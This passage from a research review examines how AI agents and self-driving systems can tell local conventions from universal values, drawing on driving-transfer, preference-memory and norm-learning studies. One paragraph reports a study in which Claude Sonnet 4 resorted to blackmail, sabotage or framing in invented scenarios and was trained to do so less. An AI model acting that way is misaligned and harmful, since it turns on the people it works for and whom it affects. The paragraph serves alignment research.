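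Later methods keep more of what the person said. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, arranges them by how much they compress feedback, from training a model on the request, the full criticism and the corrected answer together to reducing the criticism to a single number. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) is at the uncompressed end. It trains a model to produce answers that fit given feedback, first on stored examples and then on new ones. If a program reduced "leave more room when you pass a cyclist" to a score of −1, the learner would have to rediscover that the cyclist mattered. Keeping the sentence avoids this, but it can't supply a condition that the supervisor left out.

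### Stored preferences in newer models

Many assistants now keep a list of the user's preferences and read it before each reply. In *BenchPreS*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether ten models could tell when to ignore that list. They invented ten users, each with five preferences about how the assistant should write, such as using emojis or calling the user "Rambo". The models then did 39 formal writing tasks for each user, such as resolving a tax discrepancy or applying for a bank loan.

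Every model could list the stored preferences perfectly, but often used them where they didn't belong. In one loan application, a model greeted the bank's officer as "Financial Wizard". The table shows the results for four of the models, with and without an instruction to use only preferences that suited the task.

| Model | Suitable preferences used | Unsuitable preferences used | Unsuitable preferences used with the extra instruction |
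|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89% | 86% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 88% | 61% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88% | 53% | 14% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 41% | 22% |

Without the extra instruction, Gemini 3 Pro hardly distinguished between suitable and unsuitable preferences. Turning on step-by-step reasoning in two other models made them apply more preferences of both kinds. With the instruction, however, one of them, Qwen3 235B, was more selective with reasoning than without it. When models succeeded, they often listed the preferences in their reasoning, checked each against the recipient and task, and excluded those that didn't fit.

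The instruction had a much larger effect here than in the Deep Value Benchmark, where telling models to follow the value added only three percentage points. This is probably because these models already know how people write to a tax office, and the instruction prompts them to use that knowledge, but in the Deep Value Benchmark they must infer something about a particular user that nobody has written down.

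Yoon and colleagues also made the rules as clear as they could. Three of them judged whether each preference suited each task, and they kept only cases where all three agreed. They left out situations where the answer might depend on culture or a personal relationship. A local custom is likely to be harder for a model, since it may not have learned that the custom exists.

### Recording the conditions

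An agent's memory can record when a preference applies as well as the preference itself. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent, built at Meta, that keeps separate notes for each user. If an instruction is ambiguous and the notes don't help, the agent asks a question before acting. When the user corrects a mistake, the agent updates its notes.

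In one of their examples, the agent learns that Kate's favourite drink is Coke and serves her one when she is sleepy. She replies that she prefers tea when she is sleepy. The agent's first note was accurate but too broad, and her correction added the missing condition.

The researchers tested the agent on simulated users with deliberately unusual tastes. In the household tasks, 40 users each made 30 requests in a learning stage, followed by a test without feedback. The researchers then changed the users' preferences and repeated both stages. The table gives the share of test tasks that each version completed correctly.

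| Version of the agent | Before preferences changed | After preferences changed |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% |
| Memory and questions before acting | 54.1% | 35.7% |
| Memory and corrections after acting | 67.9% | 68.3% |
| Memory, questions and corrections | 70.5% | 68.8% |

After the change, the agent that could only ask questions did worse than one with no memory. Its notes looked complete, so it detected no ambiguity and stopped asking. In a second test, on online shopping, it did better after the change, reaching 56.0 per cent, compared with 70.3 per cent for the full method.

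Liang and colleagues also give a theoretical limit on the full method's mistakes. Suppose that preferences change *K* times over *T* tasks, that a share *γ* of tasks are ambiguous, and that the agent can ask *k* questions about each ambiguous task, each with *m* equally informative answers. The expected number of mistakes then grows no faster than

*K* + *γT*/*mᵏ*

Two questions with four possible answers each would cut the errors on ambiguous tasks to about a sixteenth. But questions don't reduce *K*, because the agent doesn't know that anything has changed until it makes a mistake. For example, a self-driving car with the note "keep right" would have no reason to ask which side to drive on when it first arrived in Britain, where waiting for a correction would be dangerous.

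The way the agent edits its notes could also cause mistakes. If a new correction is very similar to an old note, a language model merges the two and replaces the old text. A correction in Britain might turn "keep right" into "keep right in France and left in Britain", which would be fine. But if the merged note read only "keep left", the car would drive on the wrong side of the road when it returned to France.

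*Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) describes a safeguard that would help. Its system, CLIPR, interviews a user and writes a short list of rules, such as serving drinks cold and avoiding caffeine after lunch. It later checks its decisions against the user's verdicts. If accuracy drops unexpectedly, CLIPR may ask another question and propose a new rule. It adopts the rule only if the new list does at least as well as the old one on the decisions made since the last revision. If those decisions included journeys in France, "keep left everywhere" would fail this test, while a rule that named both countries would pass.

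The researchers tested the safeguard by having a simulated user give misleading answers. The system accepted only 8 of 33 proposed revisions, and its accuracy was 2 to 11 percentage points higher than without the safeguard. Its accuracy also improved even when the initial rules were the opposite of what the user wanted.

Averaged over several language models, CLIPR chose the preferred action 83 per cent of the time on kitchen tasks, 67 per cent on fetching household objects and 48 per cent on tidying. Its closest rival varied by task, and on at least one it was CIPHER, which infers preferences from the edits people make to a model's answers. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, who present CIPHER in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, acknowledge that the same edit can have several interpretations. CLIPR asks people directly, and it needed up to 96 per cent fewer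 calls to a language model than CIPHER.

Because the rules are in plain English, one model can use rules that another has learned. This often worked well, and sometimes better than using the model's own rules, though results varied with the task and the pair of models. Thirty people also tried the system on kitchen decisions. On familiar kinds of task, it was right 84 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for a method that kept the whole interview instead of summarising it. On unfamiliar kinds, the two methods were right 87 and 85 per cent of the time, too close to show a real difference.

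Transfer here means carrying the same preferences to a new task or a new model. Hyk and Saisubramanian assume that preferences stay stable and leave complex conditional preferences to future work. A rule such as "no caffeine after lunch" includes a simple condition, but their tests contain nothing like "keep to whichever side other drivers use", which depends on what other people do.

### Do reasons widen a rule or narrow it?

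If a supervisor explains a correction, the learner may not need to guess when it applies. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a bare choice can leave out. A user tells a chatbot, in nonsense words, that there is a "flurk" in their "glooben". One reply asks the user to rephrase in English. The other is longer and asks what the words mean, and the rater preferred it. From the choice alone, a learner might conclude that people like detail, but the rater's stated reason was that the first reply seemed dismissive.

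Their method uses such reasons to write a constitution, a list of principles for training a language model. A language model restates each reason as a general principle, and a program groups similar principles and summarises each group. It scores the summaries by how well they predict the raters' original choices. Five of the final ten principles come from these reasons, and the other five from a separate survey in which people described how AI should behave in general.

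The researchers compared this new constitution with one inferred from the choices alone. Of 51 people who saw both, 41 preferred the new one for themselves and 10 preferred the other. But this doesn't show that the reasons made the difference, because all 70 answers that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness favoured the new constitution, and those subjects were much more common in the general survey than in the raters' reasons. When another 50 people judged principles one at a time, they did not significantly prefer those from the new constitution.

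The scoring step also brings back the original ambiguity, because two principles that predict the same choices get the same score, even if only one matches the raters' reasons. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that several constitutions can explain the data equally well.

They took principles from the general survey because people rarely comment on what a model already does properly. Collecting reasons for corrections therefore misses the reasons behind what the learner already does well.

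Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) make a more direct comparison in *Teaching Claude Why*. They tested whether Claude Sonnet 4 would resort to blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime in invented scenarios, and it did so in 22 per cent of trials. They then trained it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which an assistant behaved well, which reduced the rate only to 15 per cent. When the assistant's replies in the training data also discussed the ethics of the situation, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

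The assistant avoided the bad action in both sets of training data, so showing the right behaviour was not enough. But the researchers used extra instructions to produce the second set, and its replies may have been better in other ways too.

Examples that looked quite different from the test worked better. In these, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice. About 3 million tokens (word fragments) of this advice reduced the rate of bad behaviour to about 1 per cent, as much as 85 million tokens of the scenarios did. Claude also did better on a broader assessment of its conduct. The quality of the explanations mattered a great deal. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate was 19 per cent.

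In these experiments, explanations made good behaviour spread more widely, from the advice Claude gave other people to its own actions. A supervisor who tells a self-driving car to "leave more room when you pass a cyclist" would want that correction to spread too. If she added "because a wobble could put the rider under your wheels", the car might also give more room to a child on a scooter, even though nobody had mentioned scooters.

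The rule "keep right" needs a reason that limits where it applies. If the supervisor said "because that's the side everyone here uses", the car could infer that it should stop keeping right in Britain. The same reason would also widen the rule to cover situations she hadn't mentioned, such as roadworks in France that send both directions of traffic to the left of their usual lanes.

Kutasov and colleagues measured whether good conduct spread to new situations, but they did not test whether a model would drop a trained habit once the reason for it no longer applied, as a car must when it crosses the border.

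## What happens when a driving system moves to a region with other conventions?

Researchers have moved simulated cars from Boston to Singapore and asked vision models about roads in six countries. How well a system copes depends on what differs between the regions. A car can get some local rules from a map and others from a legal code, but it can learn some only by watching people drive.

### Four kinds of difference

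The easiest differences to find are which side of the road people drive on and what the signs look like. Traffic keeps right in Boston and left in Singapore, and a lane map records the direction of every lane. Interpreting signs takes more knowledge. Japan's stop sign is an upside-down triangle, and *GEODRIVE-BENCH* (Ma, Xiao and Jiang, 2026) found that vision models often detected the sign but failed to connect it with the local rule.

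Written rules about who may go and when also differ. Drivers may usually turn right at a red light in the United States, but generally not in Japan, Britain or Singapore. Because people in Britain drive on the left, a right turn there crosses oncoming traffic, and the equivalent turn is a left. *Cross-Border Legal Adaptation of Autonomous Vehicle Design* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), which compares traffic rules, reports that British law also bans left turns at a red light.

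Other customs aren't written in any traffic code. In Pittsburgh, drivers waiting at a red light often let the first oncoming car turn left in front of them when the light goes green. A Pittsburgh driver who expected the same courtesy in another American city could cause a crash. A social scientist interviewed for *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) similarly suggested that Dutch and American cyclists may behave differently at pedestrian crossings, although both want to avoid harming anyone.

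Safety margins are harder to classify as local conventions or universal values. Britain advises drivers to stay two seconds behind the car in front, while the American rules in Yu and colleagues' comparison ask for a distance that suits the speed and conditions. The gaps drivers actually leave may differ by more or less than the advice does. Roads also leave drivers different amounts of room. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports that a simulated driver from Boston could drift off the road in Singapore, where lanes are often narrower.

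### Giving a model the local rule

GeoDrive-Bench, a test by Ma and colleagues, has 5,053 multiple-choice questions about road scenes in China, Japan, Singapore, Britain, India and the United States. The questions never name the country, so a model has to infer the country from number plates, signs and street layout, then apply the right rule.

The researchers checked that each answer depended on local rules by keeping the scene fixed and swapping in other countries' rules. This check and basic quality filtering cut about 17,000 candidate questions to 5,800, and a review of the answers removed several hundred more.

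Seven open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters scored between 42 and 61 per cent when they answered directly. Adding the relevant clause from a handbook of traffic rules raised every model's score by 12 to 19 percentage points. Asking for step-by-step reasoning without the rule lowered the scores of five of the seven. The table shows two of the models and a version of each that the researchers trained to know the rules.

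| Model and questions | No rule supplied | Relevant rule supplied | After training, no rule supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-VL-7B, all questions** | 57.9% | 70.3% | 75.7% |
| **Qwen2.5-VL-7B, perception in Japan** | 16.4% | 82.4% | 97.2% |
| **InternVL3-8B, all questions** | 61.0% | 77.2% | 77.3% |
| **InternVL3-8B, perception in Japan** | 17.6% | 95.8% | 94.1% |

Three models scored higher when given the rule without a picture of the road (65 to 66 per cent) than when given the picture without the rule (59 to 61 per cent). This is partly because a model can often guess correctly by choosing a cautious action, such as slowing down or yielding.

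The models also relied on whatever rule they were given, and their accuracy fell noticeably when the researchers supplied one that didn't match the scene. Supplying the full handbook for all six countries was not consistently better than supplying a single clause. A car that used such a model would need accurate information about which country it was in. If it still had the French rules loaded when it drove off the ferry at Dover, it might follow them even if the scene around it showed that they didn't apply.

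The training method, DriveOPD, avoids the need to supply a rule on the road. It uses one model in two roles. The teacher sees the scene, the question and the local rule, and the student sees only the scene and the question. The student produces answers, and training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's by reducing this loss:

loss = KL( *π*(answer | scene, question, rule) ‖ *π*(answer | scene, question) )

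The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. If the teacher gives "stop" a probability of 90 per cent and "carry on" 10 per cent, the loss is 1.15 when the student gives "stop" 20 per cent, 0.23 at 60 per cent and 0 at 90 per cent. The handbook refers to every country as "this country", so the teacher can't just pass on the country's name.

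In a sample of InternVL3's errors on Japanese roads, the share caused by ignorance of local rules fell from 84 to 34 per cent after training. But the model was trained and tested on the same six countries, so the results don't show how well it would do in a country whose rules it hasn't learned.

A more serious limitation is that Ma and colleagues deliberately left out manoeuvres that the same common sense governs everywhere. Their questions can therefore be used to detect a model that applies a local rule too widely, but not one that drops a universal rule. Training on such questions might teach a model that every rule depends on the country. It could then treat leaving room for cyclists as a local convention without lowering its score. The test also involves no steering, so a high score is only indirect evidence about driving.

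### Learning a new city from its map

Wang and colleagues wanted to adapt a driving policy to a new city without recording anyone driving there. Their method, NOMAD, has four steps, shown here for a move from Boston to Singapore.

1. The policy learns to imitate human drivers in Boston.
2. The researchers build a simulator from Singapore's lane map, its speed limits and an estimate of its traffic density.
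3. Copies of the policy drive around this simulator together. Each gains 1 point for reaching its destination and loses 0.75 for hitting another vehicle or leaving the road.
4. A penalty for departing from the Boston policy keeps the driving human-like.

The penalty resembles the one Cornelisse and colleagues used, except that here the human drivers come from a different city than the one where the policies are tested. The table shows how several policies did in Singapore. Realism measures how closely simulated driving matches recordings of local drivers, and higher is better. Recorded human driving scored 0.81 after the researchers converted it into the simulator's limited set of movements.

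| Policy | Reached destination | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| Imitates Boston drivers | 42% | 0.68 |
| Imitates Singapore drivers, from 3,200 scenes | 55% | 0.70 |
| Self-play in Singapore with no human data | 99% | 0.65–0.70 |
| NOMAD | 87–94% | 0.76–0.77 |

NOMAD's improvement came mostly from keeping cars on the road. The share of trips on which a car left the road fell from 36.0 to 0.9 per cent, and the share with a collision fell from 3.9 to 0.7 per cent.

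The Boston policy completed only 56 per cent of its trips in Boston, so some of the gain must have come from learning to drive better in general. However, the researchers also ran self-play in Boston and tested the result in Singapore, and it helped much less, so the local map clearly mattered too.

Some of the unadapted policy's failures were those expected of a car that had learned "keep right" as a universal rule. In one Singapore scene, two oncoming cars each drifted to their right and collided head-on after 3.3 seconds. A policy from Singapore made the opposite mistake in Boston, and NOMAD corrected both errors.

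The side of the road explained little of the Boston policy's failure rate in Singapore. When Wang and colleagues mirrored Singapore's map so that traffic kept right, the policy's success rate rose by less than two percentage points. NOMAD also helped about as much between Boston and Pittsburgh, which both drive on the right, as it did between Boston and Singapore.

A driving policy may not need to learn which side of the road to use. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) trained policies by self-play alone, without human driving to imitate. A policy trained only on American maps, where traffic keeps right, scored 0.747 for realism in Singapore, where traffic keeps left. A policy whose training included Singapore scored 0.748. The simulator penalises travel against a lane's direction, so a policy can learn to follow the lane regardless of which side of the road it is on.

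On American roads, a car that follows its lane also keeps right, so the training maps alone could not have favoured one rule over the other. Wu and colleagues credit their success to rewarding progress along the road and randomly varying how the vehicles handled. The simulated cars also started from positions in real recordings, so they did not have to choose a side first. A car that depends on a lane map lacks that guidance where the map is missing or wrong.

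Camera-based systems can use the symmetry between left and right more directly. *Saliency-Guided Domain Adaptation for Left-Hand Driving in Autonomous Steering* (2025) describes training a steering model on horizontally flipped images from right-driving roads, then training it further on Australian highways. Flipping works well for lane positions, but it reverses the writing on signs, so it cannot replace local data.

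### Customs that a map leaves out

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that local driving culture and social conventions "remain challenging to capture through map structure alone". A lane map would not show the Pittsburgh left turn, for example. Self-play could settle on any pattern of yielding that avoids collisions, while the penalty for departing from Boston's driving would favour whatever Boston drivers do.

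Self-play can still teach some yielding. At one Boston junction, a car using the unadapted Singapore policy failed to give way and caused a collision, while NOMAD's cars passed through safely. But in each test, every car used the same policy. When the researchers replaced the other cars with recordings of human drivers, NOMAD reached its destination less often. They suggest it had learned to merge and yield in ways that work only if others reciprocate. The recorded cars couldn't react, however, so the test probably exaggerates the difficulty of driving among people.

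NOMAD avoided a familiar problem with self-play, in which systems trained separately develop incompatible private conventions. Five versions from separate training runs drove together as well as each did with its own copies. The researchers attribute this to all five having learned to imitate Boston drivers. Their compatibility with one another doesn't mean that their conventions match those of Singaporean drivers, though, and the realism score doesn't directly measure horn use, signalling or courtesy gestures.

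The experiment also can't show what would happen to the rule about cyclists, because the policy observes only roads and other vehicles. Even if it could observe cyclists, nothing in the reward would protect them, so only the penalty for departing from Boston's driving would preserve a wide gap.

### What operators have disclosed

Companies that move between countries still collect local driving data. Wang and colleagues cite a Reuters report from April 2025 that Waymo would begin gathering data in Tokyo, with people driving its cars. They also cite the British company Wayve, which tried its system in 500 cities. They interpret Wayve's results as showing that a large model can drive in an unfamiliar city if the city is similar enough to those in the training data, but that it still needs local examples where the traffic is distinctly different.

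On an earnings call in January 2025, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that the company could not bring video from its Chinese cars to the United States for training, so it was using videos of Chinese streets from the internet. He named bus lanes as one of the biggest challenges, because cars may use them only at certain hours and a mistake brings an automatic fine. The car must therefore know a bus lane's hours as well as recognize the lane.

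Accounts of such moves seldom break mistakes down by type. If a car drives badly in Tokyo until it is trained on local data, outsiders can't tell whether it had been unfamiliar with the signs, the yielding customs or narrow streets. They also can't tell whether it learned anything from the new data that it shouldn't have.

### When the local custom is dangerous

In early 2022, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars in the United States because its experimental driving software could roll through stop signs. Many American drivers do the same. According to Tesla's notice to the federal road safety regulator, the feature let a car pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 miles an hour (9 km/h) only if the software detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, the view was clear enough, and every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 miles an hour or less. Tesla said it knew of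 no crashes or injuries caused by the feature, which it removed with a software update.

Tesla deliberately programmed its cars to roll through empty junctions, but a car could also pick up this habit from people. A system that imitated local drivers would see them do it every day. A supervisor who did it herself would probably never object, and the system could take her silence for approval.

Rolling through stop signs has little to do with coordination, since Tesla's feature worked only when the car detected nobody moving nearby. It saved the occupants a few seconds without making the car easier for others to predict. A full stop gives the car more time to detect someone its sensors initially missed.

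Suryana and colleagues interviewed 18 experts from research and industry, in fields such as safety, law, ethics and human behaviour. The experts wanted cars to adapt to local customs, within limits. The social scientist among them recommended adapting to local expectations about who yields. A safety consultant warned that a car should follow the rules at a roundabout even where local drivers routinely ignore them.

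The same consultant thought a car should match the speed of surrounding traffic when keeping to the posted limit would be more dangerous. Both this case and the roundabout involve a common habit that breaks the law, but the consultant's answers are consistent if the test is whether copying the habit makes people safer. A car moving much more slowly than everyone else can create a hazard, whereas a car that gives way at a roundabout usually just loses time. These are still one person's answers, and regulators may not accept the exception for speed.

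At the roundabout, the car should still expect other drivers to behave as they usually do. If it is already going round and assumes that an approaching driver will give way, it could crash, because drivers there usually don't. Another expert said that understanding how people informally break rules helps a car respond safely. A car can therefore use a bad custom to predict what other drivers will do without following the custom itself.

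The interviews also covered a case in which following the law and protecting a cyclist could conflict. An automated car comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed, on a road with double yellow lines that it must not cross. The opposite lane is empty, and the passenger is in a hurry. The car could wait, squeeze past within its lane and endanger the cyclist, or break the rule by crossing the lines to leave more room. Suryana and colleagues conclude that safety should come first and that a car may sometimes break a strict rule if the justification is good enough. They offer this as a framework for designers and have not tested it in a vehicle.

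### Loading regional rules separately

A driving system can store regional rules separately from limits that hold everywhere. The simplest way to do this is to leave the driving policy unchanged and check its plans against the local traffic code. LLaDA does this with a language model that reads the code and corrects plans that break it. Wang and colleagues consider it effective for explicit rules but not for driving skills that no code describes. Ma and colleagues note that its test was small and that the system was told which region it was in.

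Yu and colleagues propose ranking the rules of both countries by legal force. Requirements and prohibitions get a 4, desirable conduct a 3, recommendations a 2 and permissions a 1. If two rules conflict, the one with the higher number applies, and if they are tied, the destination's rule applies.

Suppose a designer adapts a British car for the United States. Britain requires it to keep left and America requires it to keep right, so both rules get a 4 and the car keeps right. Britain's ban on turning at a red light gets a 4 and America's permission to turn gets a 1, so the car waits. Waiting is legal in both countries, though it may frustrate American drivers behind the car.

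The system also offers three general policies for rules that don't conflict. Suppose the home country requires a wide gap around cyclists and the destination has no such rule. "Minimal Adjustment" keeps home rules that don't conflict with the destination's, so the car would still leave the gap. "Caution First", which combines the compatible requirements of both countries, would keep it too. "Maximum Consistency" adopts the destination's rules in full, so the car would stop leaving the gap unless something else required it.

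A rule's legal force is a poor guide to whether it is universal. Britain's rules about keeping left and giving way to emergency vehicles both get a 4 in this ranking, although the choice of side is arbitrary and giving way helps an ambulance reach a patient. Yu and colleagues support the system with a worked example and mathematical proofs, including one that the conclusions it accepts together will not contradict one another, but they did not test it in a car.

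*A Concept for Efficient Scalability of Automated Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2025) proposes adapting a car to each country with ratings instead of written rules. A general driving model first learns in simulation. Experts in each country then rate possible manoeuvres from 0 to 1, and a reward model learns to predict their ratings. Training the driving model against that reward model produces a version for that country, which engineers then adapt to particular vehicles.

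Ratings could capture customs that nobody has written down, but they combine every reason for liking a manoeuvre into one number. Suppose raters in one country give a wide pass around a cyclist 0.9 and a close pass 0.3, while raters in another give the wide pass 0.6 and the close pass 0.8 because a wide pass holds up traffic. Training would teach the second country's cars to pass closely, unless a designer added a limit that local ratings could not override. Ullrich and colleagues present a concept without experiments and say they cannot yet quantify any gain. They also leave open how finely to divide the world into regions, which matters for customs as local as the mountain district's.

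The proposal also includes swapping the component that predicts pedestrians' behaviour whenever a car changes country. This would let the car anticipate local behaviour without copying it, as it should at the roundabout. A designer could combine this component with a fixed minimum gap for cyclists and a regional file that specifies the side of the road to drive on, signs and priority rules.

Somebody would still have to decide which rules are fixed and which vary by region, and some rules have both a fixed and a regional part. For following distance, the fixed part could be a minimum gap that allows for reaction time and braking, and the regional part could be any extra gap that local drivers expect. If local drivers usually followed more closely than the minimum, the car would keep the minimum gap, even when others cut in.

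## What should an agent do when it cannot tell which kind of rule it has learned?

When a self-driving car crosses a border, its designers may not know which of its rules are local, but they still have to decide whether it should keep following each one. The better choice depends on how likely the rule is to be wrong in the new place and how much harm would come from wrongly keeping it or wrongly dropping it.

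### Weighing the two mistakes

Let *p* be the probability that a rule is a local convention that doesn't hold where the car is going. Let *K*₁ be the cost of keeping such a rule, and *K*₂ the cost of dropping a rule that reflects a real value. Keeping the rule has an expected cost of *pK*₁, and dropping it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*K*₂. The car should therefore keep the rule if

(1 − *p*)*K*₂ > *pK*₁

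Suppose the car is 90 per cent sure that leaving cyclists a wide gap was only a habit of its old country. If it was, keeping the gap wastes a little time, a loss of 1. If it wasn't, dropping the gap endangers cyclists, a loss of 20. Keeping the gap has an expected loss of 0.9 and dropping it has an expected loss of 2, so the car should keep it even though it is probably a local habit. Dropping it would make sense only if the car were more than about 95 per cent sure that the habit was local.

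Suppose the car is equally sure that "keep right" is local. Taking that rule to Britain means driving into oncoming traffic, so *K*₁ might be 1,000. Keeping the rule then has an expected loss of 900 and dropping it 2, so the car should drop it. *K*₂ ought to be higher too, because a car that wrongly switched to the left would also meet oncoming traffic. But even if *K*₂ is 1,000, dropping the rule has an expected loss of only 100.

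Caution therefore has no fixed direction. With the same 90 per cent estimate, the car should keep the gap but drop "keep right".

The formula should count all the harm done before somebody notices the mistake. If a close pass does 0.1 units of harm on average and the car makes 200 of them before anyone complains, *K*₂ is 20. The formula also adds up harms to different people. Passengers lose time while cyclists face the danger, so a designer may reasonably give the harm to cyclists extra weight.

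The least reliable number is *p*. Corrections from one country can't show whether a rule is a convention or a value, so *p* depends mostly on what the designer assumed beforehand. A designer with no idea of *p* could choose the option with the less harmful worst case. For cyclists, that means keeping the gap, because its worst case is 1 instead of 20. For the side of the road, the worst case is 1,000 either way, so the car needs more information.

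### Watching, asking and deferring

A perfectly reliable answer would remove the risk of both mistakes, so it is worth at most the smaller of their two expected losses. That is 0.9 for the cyclist rule and 100 for the side of the road, where either mistake would mean a loss of 1,000. Waiting several minutes at the ferry terminal to find out which side people drive on would be worthwhile. If finding out about cyclists would mean a loss of more than 0.9, the car should keep leaving the gap.

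The car can quickly learn which side of the road to drive on by watching traffic. Suppose that one observation in a hundred is misleading, because the driver is on the wrong side or the car misjudges the scene. Copying the first driver it sees reduces the car's expected loss from 100 to 10. If it watches a second driver too, and falls back on its original guess when the two disagree, the expected loss drops to about 2. The car should stop watching once another observation would reduce the expected loss by less than the delay would add.

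Watching is much less useful for the cyclist rule, because drivers may squeeze past cyclists even in a country where most people think they shouldn't. If close passes are equally common whether or not people there value cyclists' safety, *p* will still be 90 per cent after the car has watched a thousand such passes.

Asking people is better for this purpose, but the agent has to know when to ask. Asking questions helped Liang and colleagues' agent with household tasks until people's preferences changed. The agent then stopped asking because its notes looked complete. A designer could avoid this by having the car ask questions whenever it crosses a border, even if it has a note that seems to answer them.

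Agents can also give up too much to get information, as GPT-5.2 did in Hayler and colleagues' ten-round game when it removed the wall every time instead of establishing a code. Once a self-driving car has learned which side of the road to use in Britain, it shouldn't stop to check at every junction.

Deferring to a local authority works well for conventions that an authority can set, such as which side of the road to drive on. Sweden's government could change that rule because drivers expected one another to obey. No government can make a close pass safer by permitting it, so a car shouldn't stop leaving a gap when it passes just because the local code doesn't require one. The code also won't help with an unwritten custom like the Pittsburgh left turn.

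An agent could also work out what a rule is for. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) suggests treating rules as stored conclusions about what people would agree to, and returning to fuller reasoning when circumstances change. For example, a sign reading "emergency vehicles only" may no longer matter once the emergency is over. A car in Britain could reason that drivers would agree to keep to the same side of the road and that cyclists would insist on having room. But it would need a good model of everyone's interests, which a car that has only received corrections may not have.

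### Can language models learn a local rule by watching?

*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model could join a group whose rule nobody had explained. Two established members and a newcomer discussed difficult exam questions. The members shared their reasoning with the newcomer only if its message followed a hidden rule, such as replacing "because" with the invented word "brimble". Otherwise they replied "No response."

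The newcomer didn't reliably learn the rules just by remembering the last ten debates, even with a leading model. It did much better with an added component that inferred the rule and edited its messages to fit, though results varied with the type of rule and the model.

The researchers then gave the members personal habits that the group didn't enforce. The newcomer copied these too, and the versions of the newcomer that followed the real rule best also tended to copy the most habits. In one case, the real rule required only a certain symbol, but the rule the model inferred also required a second symbol and the words "side" and "velmish". Components that compared accepted messages with rejected ones, or otherwise used rejections, reduced the copying but didn't solve the problem.

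In a further test, the newcomer had a limit of 200 words, and some members had long-winded habits such as writing a sonnet before answering. Accuracy and rule-following both fell steeply in nearly every version, whereas a selective learner would have ignored the sonnets. Preschool children do better, since earlier experiments found that they copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a downside.

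Wynn and colleagues propose that future systems check whether the group would still have rejected a message if one behaviour had been different. An agent could sometimes test this by leaving that behaviour out, which is harmless if the behaviour is a greeting. A car shouldn't test the cyclist rule this way, because doing so would put a cyclist at risk.

### Why arbitrary rules are not disposable

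Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) argue in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* that it could be a mistake for an agent to ignore an arbitrary rule in the place where it applies, even if it is what they call a silly rule. A silly rule is one that gives nobody else a direct material benefit when a person follows it, such as a dress code or the custom of waving thanks to a driver who gives way. "Keep right" is arbitrary but not silly, because following it prevents collisions.

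The paper describes how the Awá people of Brazil make arrows. The men use only dark feathers, smoke them over a fire, and carry far more arrows than they need. On nine foraging trips they carried 402 arrows and used nine. A machine that learned only what makes an arrow work might drop these practices, but the Awá treat them as rules and mock the one man who makes very long arrows with bright feathers.

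Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a simulation to show how such rules could help a group. Each group had 100 members, some of whom punished rule-breakers. In each encounter, one member was the potential victim of a breach and another was a bystander. If an important rule was at stake, the victim gained 1 when the bystander was a punisher and lost 1 otherwise. If a silly rule was at stake, the victim neither gained nor lost anything but still learned whether the bystander was a punisher. Punishers gave up a small amount in every encounter to show that they would punish, and members could leave the group if they thought it had too few punishers.

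Suppose a nervous member starts with an estimate that 60 per cent of the others are punishers, based on the equivalent of only two observations. One encounter with a non-punisher lowers her estimate to 40 per cent, which is too low for membership to be worthwhile. If she also has nine encounters over silly rules, and six of the ten bystanders she has now seen are punishers, her estimate stays at 60 per cent. Silly rules therefore give members low-stakes evidence about whether the important rules will be enforced.

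When the researchers reduced members' confidence in groups where 60 per cent were punishers, about three-quarters of the groups in which nine in ten encounters involved silly rules survived for 250 time steps. These groups kept 50 members on average, while groups with fewer silly rules lost more of theirs. When only 40 per cent were punishers, groups with many silly rules broke up sooner, which was better for their members. But silly rules helped only when signalling was a small burden. In groups whose members were already confident, they only added to the burden and made collapse more likely.

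Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, tested a related idea with agents that learned by trial and error. The agents earned 4 points for each berry they ate, but berries of one of the 24 colours were poisonous. A hundred steps after eating a poisonous berry, an agent began to get only 1 point per berry, so it was hard to tell which colour had caused the drop.

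Each population learned under one of three conditions. In the first, no colour was taboo. In the second, eating the poisonous colour left a mark that only other agents could see, and punishing a marked agent earned a net 15 points. In the third, eating one harmless colour left the same mark.

In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Koster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022), agents without a taboo never learned to avoid the poison. Agents with a second taboo, on a harmless berry, avoided the poison better than agents with one taboo and were less likely to relapse into punishing agents that had done nothing wrong. But their total reward was higher only in the middle stages of training, because punishing agents for eating a harmless berry is wasteful. The paper's explanation for the improvement is that an extra rule gives agents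 more chances to learn how to enforce rules in general.

In both studies, the researchers supplied the rules, so the results don't explain how silly rules arise. Both studies also concern groups whose members share the rules. This gives a self-driving car some reason to learn local customs, but no reason to take them to another country. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ask, but don't answer, whether large numbers of self-driving cars that ignored silly rules would make it harder for human drivers to judge how well others enforce the important ones.

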